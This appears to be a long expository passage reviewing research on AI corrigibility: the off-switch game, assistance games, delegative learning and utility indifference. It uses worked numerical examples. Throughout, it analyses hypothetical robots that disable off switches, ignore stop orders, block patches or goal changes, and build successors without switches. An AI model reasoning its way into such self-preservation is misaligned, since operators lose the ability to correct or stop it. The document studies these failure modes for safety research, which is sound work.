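If the designer counts shutdown as another irreversible catastrophe, like a flood, Kosoy's learner would have a reason to lock the cabinet. This robot would behave the same as before, because its algorithm never uses the reward. Only the theorem's guarantee would change, to say that the robot will avoid shutdown nearly as well as its mentor would in its place. If the mentor would leave the cabinet open, the robot has no regret when it does the same and the operator switches it off. But the mentor might be a night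 manager with orders to keep the filling line running no matter what. The robot would then learn to obstruct the switch, and the theorem would guarantee that it does so nearly as well as the manager. The same applies if the designer counts a change of goal as a catastrophe.

One result in the proof applies directly to the switch, though Plaut and colleagues don't use it this way. In any round, the robot's probability of being in any given set of situations differs from the mentor's by an amount that approaches zero for longer runs. In the million-round example, the difference is about three percentage points. If the mentor would never leave the switch jammed, the probability that the robot's switch is jammed in any given round is at most about 3%. So this design can give some assurance about an external switch, but it depends on the mentor's habits rather than on what the operator wants at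 that moment.

### A mentor for a reward maximizer

The theorem guarantees only that the imitator will do about as well as its mentor. To do better, an agent can use the mentor only for exploration and maximize reward the rest of the time, as Mentee does. But once such an agent rarely defers, it has a reward maximizer's usual incentive to resist shutdown.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) restrain a maximizer by making it averse to anything new. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a large negative reward, −*L*, is also possible. After a long period of high rewards, it has little to gain from a novel action and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. If *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −*L* forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

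This agent, too, defers less over time. The expected number of times the mentor takes over for safety has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. The agent also hands control to the mentor at random to explore, but the probability of starting such a period falls from 10% in round 1,000 to 1% in round 1,000,000.

The restraint on novel actions lasts longer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the maximizing part of the agent is never the first to cause an event if a short enough computer program can recognize the event and *L* is large enough. "The robot locks the switch cabinet" could be such an event. The robot would then not be the first to lock it, however much reward that would save.

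Precedents weaken this protection. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum needed, the guarantee covers the first 36 times anyone locks the cabinet through the robot's controls. A mentor who locks the cabinet every night will use up the guarantee in just over a month. The designer can choose a narrower event, such as locking the cabinet while the operator is walking towards it, but each extra bit in the program that recognizes the event doubles the *L* required. A larger *L* also rules out more innovations that would be harmless, including any achievement beyond the mentor's abilities. The agent is also an idealization, because no computer could carry out its calculations exactly.

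Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor who has taken over can shut the agent down. The agent plans as if no mentor would take over, so it has no reason to prevent a takeover. But the agent's own prediction triggers the takeover, and that prediction may be good when the operator is worried. In that case the operator needs an external switch, and the agent will leave the switch alone only if the guarantee about novel events covers interfering with it.

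### New goals and successors

The operator can change the behaviour of Plaut and colleagues' robot by giving different answers, and the robot has no incentive to resist this. It has no reward function for the operator to rewrite, and it has beliefs about what the operator does but not about what the operator wants. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, has argued elsewhere that machines should remain uncertain about human preferences, which would give them a different reason to defer.

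The robot may adapt very slowly, however. Suppose the operator has chosen fast pours for two years and now wants slow ones, and the robot considers only the rules "always fast" and "always slow". Each random check reduces the weight of the rule that the operator's answer contradicts, always by the same factor, so the robot needs about two more years of slow answers before it is as likely to predict a slow pour as a fast one. The theorem doesn't cover this period, because it assumes the mentor's rule never changes. Erasing the robot's records and weights would be faster, and the robot would obstruct that only if it had learned to do so from the mentor.

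A maximizer with a mentor still has the usual reason to resist a new goal. Ebtekar and Cohen don't discuss goal changes, but their theorem also implies that the agent would not be the first to block an update, if a short enough program could recognize the blocking.

Successors are harder to control in both designs. The imitator builds the machines it predicts its mentor would build. Two 10,000-line programs may differ only in the line that connects the off switch, and many similarity measures would rate them as almost identical. A robot that has seen the operator install one might then install the other without asking.

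Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent might create a successor without the Golden Handcuffs, and that a mentor who then takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. Their theorem would rule out the first such successor if a short program could recognize it from the agent's actions and observations. Recognizing a successor this way may be difficult because it can take many forms, and they leave preventing unsafe successors to future work.

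## The off-switch game

The learners described so far ask for help because they don't know what an action will do, or what a mentor would do in their place. A robot may know both and still not know whether a person would like the result. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show when this uncertainty gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch working.

### Three moves

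Suppose the designer replaces the store robot's goal of filling orders with the goal of serving the operator. The robot is deciding whether to run the filling line overnight. It can predict the extra orders and the noise, but not how much the operator minds complaints from the neighbours. Let *U* be the value of the night run to the operator, with the robot being off counted as 0. The operator knows *U* but can't write it down correctly as a goal for the robot. The robot has only a probability for each possible value of *U*.

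The robot moves first and has three options.

- It can act at once and bypass the operator, for instance by disabling the off switch. The result is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait. It then announces its plan, and the operator either presses the switch, which is worth 0, or lets the robot go ahead, which is worth *U*.

The game ends there. Both players want the result that is best for the operator, and a rational operator presses the switch exactly when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. If the robot decides alone, it has to make the same choice whatever *U* turns out to be, so the best it can expect is the average of *U* or 0, whichever is larger. With E for the average over the robot's beliefs, the gain from waiting is

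Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative. max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the night run is worth 2 and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once is worth 1.3 on average. Waiting is worth 1.8, because the operator lets the good plan through and stops the bad one. The gain of 0.5 is the 10% chance of harm multiplied by the harm of 5. A robot that expected the plan to be bad would also gain by waiting, because the operator might approve a good plan that the robot would have dropped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. They compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers a decision-maker's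 expected value.

The argument depends on a link between the operator's choice and *U*. The robot has a reason to wait only if it treats a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. If the operator pressed the switch one time in ten regardless of the plan, waiting would be worth 90% of 1.3, or 1.17, and the robot would do better to act.

### How confidence shrinks the gain

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work with a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *μ* and spread (standard deviation) *σ*. For a rational operator, the gain becomes

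Δ = *σ* × φ(*μ*/*σ*) − |*μ*| × Φ(−|*μ*|/*σ*)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

| Mean | Spread | Chance that the plan is harmful | Gain from waiting | Gain if waiting costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.399 | 0.389 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | −0.01 |

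The robot in the last row is confident and gains only slightly from waiting. A penalty of 0.01 for waiting is enough to make it act immediately, while the two less certain robots still wait. With a mean of 1 and that penalty, the robot waits only if its spread is above about 0.58.

Waiting usually has a downside, as Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, because the person has to listen to the proposal and think about it while the robot stands idle. They imagine a household robot that, before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, asks whether it should shut off. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless.

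The game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as one move, but as Freedman and Gleave note, a robot that sometimes acts without asking may still shut down when a person tells it to. The drawback of asking gives the store robot a reason to skip the announcement, but no reason to sabotage a switch on the wall, since a rational operator would use the switch only when doing so improves the outcome. Yet a robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to protect the switch either, because it expects the same value with or without it. If the switch cabinet stood in the way of a drum the robot was moving, the robot could just as well move the drum through the cabinet as around it.

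### An operator who makes mistakes

Real operators sometimes press the switch when they shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler wouldn't know when to stop it, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

In the game's model of human error, the operator makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The operator lets the plan go ahead with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)), where *U* is the plan's value to the operator and *β* measures how unreliable the operator is. With a *β* of 0.5, the operator stops a plan worth 1 about 12% of the time, and a plan worth only 0.1 about 45% of the time. A robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to accept even a small chance of error, so if it knows that *U* is 1, it acts at once rather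 than wait for an expected value of 0.88.

An uncertain robot will accept some operator error. If its belief about an action's value is normal with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the paper's formulas imply that waiting for the operator is best as long as *β*, the operator's noise level, is below *σ*²/(2|*μ*|). At that limit, the operator would make the wrong choice as often as the robot would by following its own best guess, so the robot waits if it expects the operator to be right more often than itself. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the operator may be wrong in up to 16% of cases. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the limit is about one case in 32,000, which no human operator is likely to meet.

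Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the bell curve and the particular pattern of errors. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the chance that the operator decides correctly in each of the two cases. Waiting is then worth

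chance of a good plan × chance that the operator allows it × average benefit
− chance of a bad plan × chance that the operator allows it × average harm

The robot does better to act at once than to wait if the benefit it expects the operator to block by mistake exceeds the harm it expects the operator to prevent. The paper's corollary comparing the two options is wrong as printed, because its formula implies that the robot would never prefer to act. The theorem also has a misprint in its last term, but the proof gives the correct term.

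If the operator errs equally often whatever the stakes, a robot whose estimate has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 tolerates an error rate of about 7%, compared with the 16% it accepts from an operator who errs mainly when little is at stake. For the confident robot, the limit falls to about one error in 560,000 decisions.

Whether the robot defers also depends on which kind of error the operator makes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the night run is good, with an average benefit of 10, and a 20% chance that it is bad, with an average harm of 20. An operator who recognizes 90% of bad plans prevents an expected harm of 3.6. If the same operator also stops more than 45% of good plans, the expected loss is greater than 3.6, so the robot bypasses the switch. But if the operator never stops a good plan, the robot will wait even if the operator misses nearly all the bad ones. A robot that is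 inclined to act therefore has more reason to bypass an operator who stops good plans than one who misses bad ones.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken human as trying to minimize their own utility. This is an odd way to model a person, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because with only two options the wrong choice is always the worse one. Benavoli and colleagues instead add random noise to the human's judgement and let the robot estimate *U* from the human's earlier choices. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices in each. Robots that kept only their best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that also tracked the uncertainty of that estimate sometimes did. They also prove that once communication reduces utility, a robot with no uncertainty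 never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The extra uncertainty had that effect, but the robot was most useful to customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from exaggerating the uncertainty grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

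Unwarranted certainty is the more dangerous error. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a robot of this general type may ignore a shutdown command if its model of the human's reward contains a mistake, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. In the off-switch game, a programming error might lead the robot to rule out every negative value of *U*. It would then see no benefit in waiting and would treat any press of the switch as the operator's mistake. The theorem guarantees a gain from waiting only as judged by the robot's own beliefs, so it can't protect the operator if those beliefs exclude the truth.

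### When the robot knows something the operator does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to *U*. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) let each player see only part of the situation. The robot chooses among the same three moves based on what it has seen. If it waits, the human decides based on what the human has seen. Both know the rules and receive the same payoff. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies that gives the highest average payoff.

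In one of their examples, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
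| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person with version 1.0 can't tell whether running the code would bring +3 or −5, so they expect −1 on average and switch the assistant off. A person with version 2.0 expects +2 and lets the assistant go ahead. Over the four combinations, the average payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs the older code at once and waits only when it has the newer code. When the assistant waits, the person then knows it has the newer code, and lets it run the code only if the computer runs version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of strategies does as well. But when the computer runs version 1.0 and the assistant has the older code, the assistant runs it without waiting for the person, who, if rational, would have switched the assistant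 off.

The assistant avoids shutdown here because the person would decide without a fact that only the assistant has. If it could tell the person which code it had, always waiting would give an average payoff of 2, the best possible. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot loses nothing by always waiting if the human already knows everything relevant it has seen, or if it can pass on everything it has seen.

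Partial remedies, such as giving the person more information, can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one kind of code without waiting. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but gives the person fewer chances to use the switch. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can also reduce how often it waits.

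Garber and colleagues argue that it matters if the assistant bypasses the person, even when it does so only to raise the person's own payoff, because the payoff may leave out some of what the person cares about. Also, if the store robot runs the line against the operator's likely wishes, the operator can't easily tell whether the robot knew something important or had misunderstood its goal.

A robot can also carry out a bad plan because the operator lacks information that the robot has. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way and that the stack will fall. The robot can only carry on or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard. Carrying on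 is worth −840 to the operator if there is a hazard and +430 if there isn't, or +49 on average. An operator who judges by that average would approve the plan even if the robot asked, so the robot avoids the penalty by carrying on without asking, and brings down the stack.

The failure disappears if both sides treat a request as a warning. The operator then stops the robot whenever it asks, and the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard. Tong calculates that, before anyone knows whether there is a hazard, this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than always carrying on, even though the robot is only 50% sure that the operator has these preferences. So a veto may do little to protect the operator unless the operator knows what it means when the robot waits.

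### Compared with delegative learning

The off-switch game and Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning both give a robot a reason to defer that weakens as it becomes confident, but the robots are uncertain about different things. Kosoy's learner knows its reward function and asks because an action might lead into a trap. The robot in the off-switch game may know exactly what its plan will do to the store but wait because it doesn't know how the operator would value the result. It can therefore take into account an operator's objection to the noise. Once Kosoy's learner is sure that being off is a trap, it may lock the switch cabinet even if the operator is thinking clearly. In the off-switch game, a robot that is sure of *U* is indifferent between acting and deferring to a rational operator, but it too would rather act if the operator is fallible.

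The operator in the off-switch game also has less power than Kosoy's advisor. When Kosoy's learner delegates, the advisor chooses any action, such as turning the left valve. In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action, such as turning the right valve, and the operator can only allow or stop it. The operator's job is easier in one respect, because they never have to find a good action, as a sane advisor sometimes must. But they have to judge the robot's plans, which may be harder than avoiding danger in their own actions.

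The value of shutdown also differs between the models. For Kosoy's learner, shutdown can be a trap. Rewards are never negative, so if being off earns nothing, shutdown can't be an improvement. In the off-switch game, shutdown is an ordinary option, and it is sometimes the best one because *U* can be negative. The game also has only one round, so shutdown doesn't cause the loss of any later work.

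The designer could include such a loss by raising *U*. Suppose the robot's belief has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and being off would also lose the operator work worth 3 on later days. Relative to being off, the mean rises to 4, and the gain from waiting drops from 0.083 to 0.000007. The robot still prefers to wait for a rational operator, but almost any disadvantage to waiting, or doubt about the operator's judgement, would reverse that preference. In repeated play, the robot also learns what the operator wants, which can remove the uncertainty that made it wait.

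The game does not include goal modification. The robot's goal is always to serve the operator's utility, and the operator's choice can change only what the robot believes about that utility. Wängberg and colleagues remark that people can alter an agent while it is off, if it permits shutdown. But a robot that foresaw the alteration would no longer value being off at 0, because it would have to account for everything the altered machine might do. A mistaken rewrite could harm the operator for much longer than one cancelled night run, so the robot would have more reason to doubt a fallible operator who wanted to rewrite it than one who only wanted it off for the night.

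## Agents uncertain of human preferences, after they have learned

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a working assistant would serve the same person for months and learn from each answer.

### One payoff, known to one player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a longer game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward in every round. The reward depends on a fixed parameter *θ*, which describes what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and learns from what the human does. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Kosoy's delegative inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this game.

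The robot does not adopt the human's desires. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make them coffee, not to want coffee itself. Finding the best strategy in such a game is very hard in practice. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach. This 2025 system works in the video game Minecraft with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.49 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes the person chose as if working alone, it concludes from two staples only that *θ* is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of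 each instead, their own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The robot makes its batch in the "deployment phase", when it acts without supervision and can learn nothing more about *θ*. In this phase, it maximizes the average reward over the values of *θ* it still considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in the off-switch paper that such an agent behaves exactly as if that average were its known goal. Uncertainty therefore gives a robot a reason to defer only while it expects to learn something from the human's choices.

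### A stop order

Suppose the store robot runs the filling line at night. The run is worth +1 to the operator if the plan is good and −10 if it is bad. The operator orders a stop with probability 0.9 if the plan is bad, and with probability 0.05, by mistake, if it is good. The robot can keep running the line despite the order.

| Chance of a bad plan before the order | Chance after the order | Expected value of continuing | Robot's choice |
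|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | −6.3 | Stops |
| 1% | 15% | −0.7 | Stops |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.8 | Continues |

The order is 18 times as likely if the plan is bad as if it is good, so receiving it always multiplies the odds of a bad plan by 18. The robot stops if the resulting probability is above 1 in 11, so it obeys only if it already thought the probability of a bad plan was above about 0.55%.

A robot can get below that level quickly. If the plan is the same every night and the operator judges it afresh each time, a night without an order divides the odds that the plan is bad by 9.5. A robot that starts with a 10% probability that the plan is bad is at 1.2% after one night without an order and 0.12% after two, so it ignores an order given on the third night. The operator may have slept through the first two nights, but a robot whose model doesn't include that possibility still treats the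 lack of an order as approval.

This robot treats an order as evidence about the goal itself, whereas Kosoy's 2019 learner could treat one only as evidence about the store. Orders still influence the robot less as it becomes confident.

How much an order changes the robot's estimate also depends on how the robot thinks people choose their orders. An independent order from a second person would raise the 1.8% to 24%, and the robot would stop. A repeated order from the same operator might add nothing, since the operator could be making the same mistake twice. The operator could also reserve a special word for emergencies. If the robot expected to hear that word by mistake only once in 10,000 good plans, hearing it would raise the probability that the plan is bad from 0.1% to 90%.

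Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a similar effect with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, someone who wants the first shape has to put a block on the side, while someone who wants the second could put it on the side or on top. A standard robot, which assumes that people act as if they were alone, learns little from a block on the side. If it starts out more than two-thirds confident that the person wants the second shape, nothing the person does will stop it from building that shape. A robot that interprets the person's moves as deliberate hints can identify the right shape after one move, whatever it believed at first. But this works only in tasks where people can match goals to actions unambiguously, and an order to stop a long plan may not be such a clear hint.

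### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has argued that uncertainty about human preferences would not make a capable AI accept shutdown, even while it is still uncertain. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmer screams and tries to switch it off.

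The AI rules out the blue paperclips. If it now guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of the possible value. Suppose people would achieve 60% if they switched it off and pursued their own goal. The AI then expects more value from shutdown than from guessing, and the difference is larger when there are a million possible goals instead of two.

But the AI can also stay on, find out what people want, and then do it. If it is better at making things than people are, it might expect to achieve 95% this way, so it resists the shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in 2016. The human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and they noted that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

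The AI can resist shutdown before it finishes learning, because it already has a reason to stay on if it foresees that it will know enough later. It can also resist while still uncertain. Once it expects no more useful evidence, it acts on the average of its remaining beliefs about human preferences, and it has the same reason to protect that average as any other agent has to protect a fixed goal.

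A designer might try to keep the AI deferring by making it believe that it can't learn the right goal from watching people. But if people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, the AI also has no reason to think they would pursue it after a shutdown. Deference is worthwhile because people's behaviour is linked to the right goal, and that link also lets the AI learn enough to stop deferring.

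Garber and colleagues prove a related result for the one-round game in which each player sees only part of the situation. If the robot already knows everything relevant that the human has seen, or the human can communicate it all, the pair can do as well as possible without the robot ever waiting. Even a robot that is sure of its operator's preferences therefore has a reason to stop when the operator sees something odd on a camera, because the operator knows a fact that the robot doesn't. The robot no longer has that reason once the operator has described what the camera shows.

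### Whether the robot would be right to continue

Defenders of assistance games reply that a robot with the right range of candidate goals should continue. Suppose 0.1% of plans are bad, as the confident store robot believes. Out of 100,000 plans, the operator would rightly stop 90 bad ones and mistakenly stop 4,995 good ones. Obeying every order would prevent a loss of 900 but give up a gain of 4,995, so the operator is better off if the robot ignores the orders. But if the robot is wrong and 10% of plans are bad, obeying would prevent a loss of 90,000 and give up a gain of only 4,500.

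Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers on these games, replied this way in an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten. He objected that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad enough range of candidate goals, the AI would keep learning and asking. Even if the range omitted the true utility function but included one that was only 0.1% off, people would probably still do far better than on their own. Russell also doubted that the AI could always safely stay on to observe. If staying on might do harm, for instance because the AI is blocking a railway line, an uncertain AI would ask first.

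Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on a goal far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that needs no correction, but it would not make the AI accept correction, so if its makers had left out one line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

Russell and Yudkowsky make different assumptions about the learning rule. Russell assumes that the candidate preferences include the true ones or something close to them, and that the robot interprets human behaviour well enough to find them. Yudkowsky assumes that the rule will fail, and that the AI can gather information and act on it better than people can. If Russell is right, resisting shutdown does little harm. But people want an off switch partly in case the rule is wrong, and in that case the reply offers no protection.

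Both sides also assume that there is a right answer to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. The store's operator, for example, may be unable to rank more orders against fewer spills. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time. The person has made no mistake, but they may look irrational to the robot, which weakens the robot's reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's other tasks, rather than relying on uncertainty.

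### A plus for a minus

A programming error can make a robot confident and wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey considers a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus. If so, the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human advises. This loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The most anyone can gain in a game is 2, so the human loses on average.

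An off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot sees no reason to. If the designer hard-wires the robot to obey, the human can advise the safe action every time and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. The average result is then 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it, because the human occasionally gives a random order that might shut it down. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, since a robot without the error would then shut itself down too.

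Trial periods can also miss errors. Under one proposal, the robot obeys the human for a while and keeps obeying if its model predicts the human badly. Carey imagines a robot that mistakes two different actions for one. It sees the human repeatedly choose the good action and concludes that its predictions are perfect. After the trial it always performs the bad action, so it will never shut down if shutting down was the good one.

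Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot would also need a reason not to remove the module.

### A hundred rounds

Even without errors in its code, a robot may refuse to shut down because it has more chances to be useful. Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 each time and another worth +1. The robot proposes the −1 action, and the human tells it to shut off. It would obey if there were only one round, but with 99 left, it can stay on, do nothing for the rest of this round, and propose the other action in the next. If the human approves, the pair can still gain 99.

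Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. "Shut off" then means that no action is worth taking, so the robot has no reason to disobey. This fix can fail if the human can make mistakes. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that the human meant "wait", and the other action is good, staying on is worth up to about 1 and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot has a reason to disobey.

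People probably make more mistakes when judging long, complicated plans. The robot could ask about one simple step at a time, but the number of questions then grows with the number of rounds, until the robot does better by skipping some questions.

Freedman and Gleave think the approach may still be useful. A robot that disobeys a shutdown order only by sitting idle until it can ask again is less dangerous than one that carries on with the rejected plan. They think such nearly corrigible behaviour may protect people from the worst outcomes, though nobody had yet defined it precisely. The store robot that ignores a stop order on the third night would not count as nearly corrigible.

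### Choosing what to learn

In the cases so far, the robot has learned too little or become too confident in what it learned. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that can influence what they learn. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer determines which career is rewarded. The reward is 10 for banker and 1 for doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her reduced either reward by 1, because 9 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking its father.

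If both parents would say "doctor", the child can expect more reward by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked gave each career a probability of one half, so it went straight to the banker's money and expected 4.9. It earned −0.1 by the reward its parents would have named, while an agent that acted on what the mother would have said earned 0.9.

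Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can arrange to have its goal reversed, so that it is rewarded for losing. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the program hasn't rigged the process, but it now has a much easier task. A process is safer if it is uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change.

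An ideal assistance game has this property because *θ* is fixed before the robot acts, so the robot can't change *θ* to make the operator easier to please. The operator can't change *θ* either, so a real change of mind is as hard to accommodate here as it is for Kosoy's delegative inverse learner.

A designer could let people change what the robot learns from while the robot is running, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that the learning process would then almost certainly be riggable. They suggest a counterfactual goal instead, such as the reward the operator would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had turned the robot on. The robot can't influence what the operator would have written, but an operator who changes their mind because of something the robot did can't update the goal to match.

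### Rewriting the learner

The robot accepts a correction to its beliefs if it finds the evidence strong enough, but it may resist a correction to the rule by which it forms them. Suppose the operator discovers that the robot has been counting silence as approval and wants to install a patch that would make it obey every stop order. The robot estimates that 0.1% of plans are bad, and on that estimate the patch would lose about 0.04 per plan. The robot therefore has a reason to block the patch, but that reason depends on the estimate the patch is meant to correct. Yudkowsky made the same point about the rule that turns evidence into a goal, writing that the AI "still wouldn't let you edit the meta utility function".

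Kosoy's learner with a known reward resists a new goal because it would fill fewer orders under that goal. The assistance robot resists the patch because it expects the patch to serve the operator worse. The operator can change the robot's mind with evidence, which would not work on a learner that is sure of its reward. But the robot interprets that evidence using the rule the operator is trying to replace.

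The same difficulty arises when the robot builds a successor. It will give the second machine an off switch if it thinks the operator wants one, or if it expects the operator's decisions to improve the results. Once it is confident about the operator's preferences and expects the operator to make mistakes, it has a reason to leave the switch out, because the switch would let the operator interrupt the work. Carey notes that a robot taking another route to avoid its switch can also represent a robot that turns itself into a machine without one. Kosoy's learner would at least delegate its first decisions about successors, whereas the assistance robot asks only when it is unsure what the operator wants and expects the answer to help.

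## Utility indifference

The assistance robot obeys only to learn what the operator wants, so it stops obeying once it is sure enough. A designer can instead leave the robot's beliefs unchanged and correct its utility function so that the robot expects the same value whether or not the operator presses the off button. Stuart Armstrong described this method, utility indifference, in 2010, and Soares, Armstrong and colleagues worked out a version of it in 2015.

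### Making a press worth as much as no press

Their model has three steps. The robot takes a first action, *a*₁. It then makes an observation, *o*, which includes whether the operator has pressed the button. Finally it takes a second action, *a*₂. The designer supplies two utility functions: *U*ₙ measures how well the robot does its normal work, and *U*ₛ measures how well it shuts down. The robot maximizes a combination of the two:

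- if the operator does not press the button, *U* = *U*ₙ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂)
- if the operator presses it, *U* = *U*ₛ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁)

The correction term is

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁]

Each E is the average value the robot expects in that case after taking *a*₁. The first part of the correction adds the value the robot would have expected from continuing to work, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the value it expects from the shutdown, so it has no reason to cause one.

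Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the store robot and an orderly shutdown is worth 1. The correction is then 9, so the robot expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Disabling the button would reduce the value of its work by 0.01. Without the correction, and with a one-in-ten chance of a press, the robot would expect 9.1 if it left the button alone and 9.99 if it disabled it. With the correction, it expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and still 9.99 if it disables it, so it has a reason not to disable it.

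This result holds however likely a press is and however certain the robot is that its goal is right. Unlike Kosoy's learner and the assistance robot, this robot would gain nothing by interfering even if it knew everything about the store and the operator. The operator's judgement, which mattered in the off-switch game, doesn't matter here, because a mistaken press is worth 10 to the robot, like any other press.

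The correction depends only on the robot's first action, so the robot can no longer change it once the button is pressed. From then on it can only increase *U*ₛ, so it shuts down.

The correction has to be the right size. If the designer fixed it at 5, a press would be worth only 6, and the robot would try to prevent one. At 20, a press would be worth 21, and the robot might do damage to get the operator to press the button. Even a correction of 9 fails if it stays fixed, because a large new contract could raise the value of normal work to 15, or a breakdown could lower it to 4. The robot therefore has to recalculate the correction as its actions and observations change its prospects.

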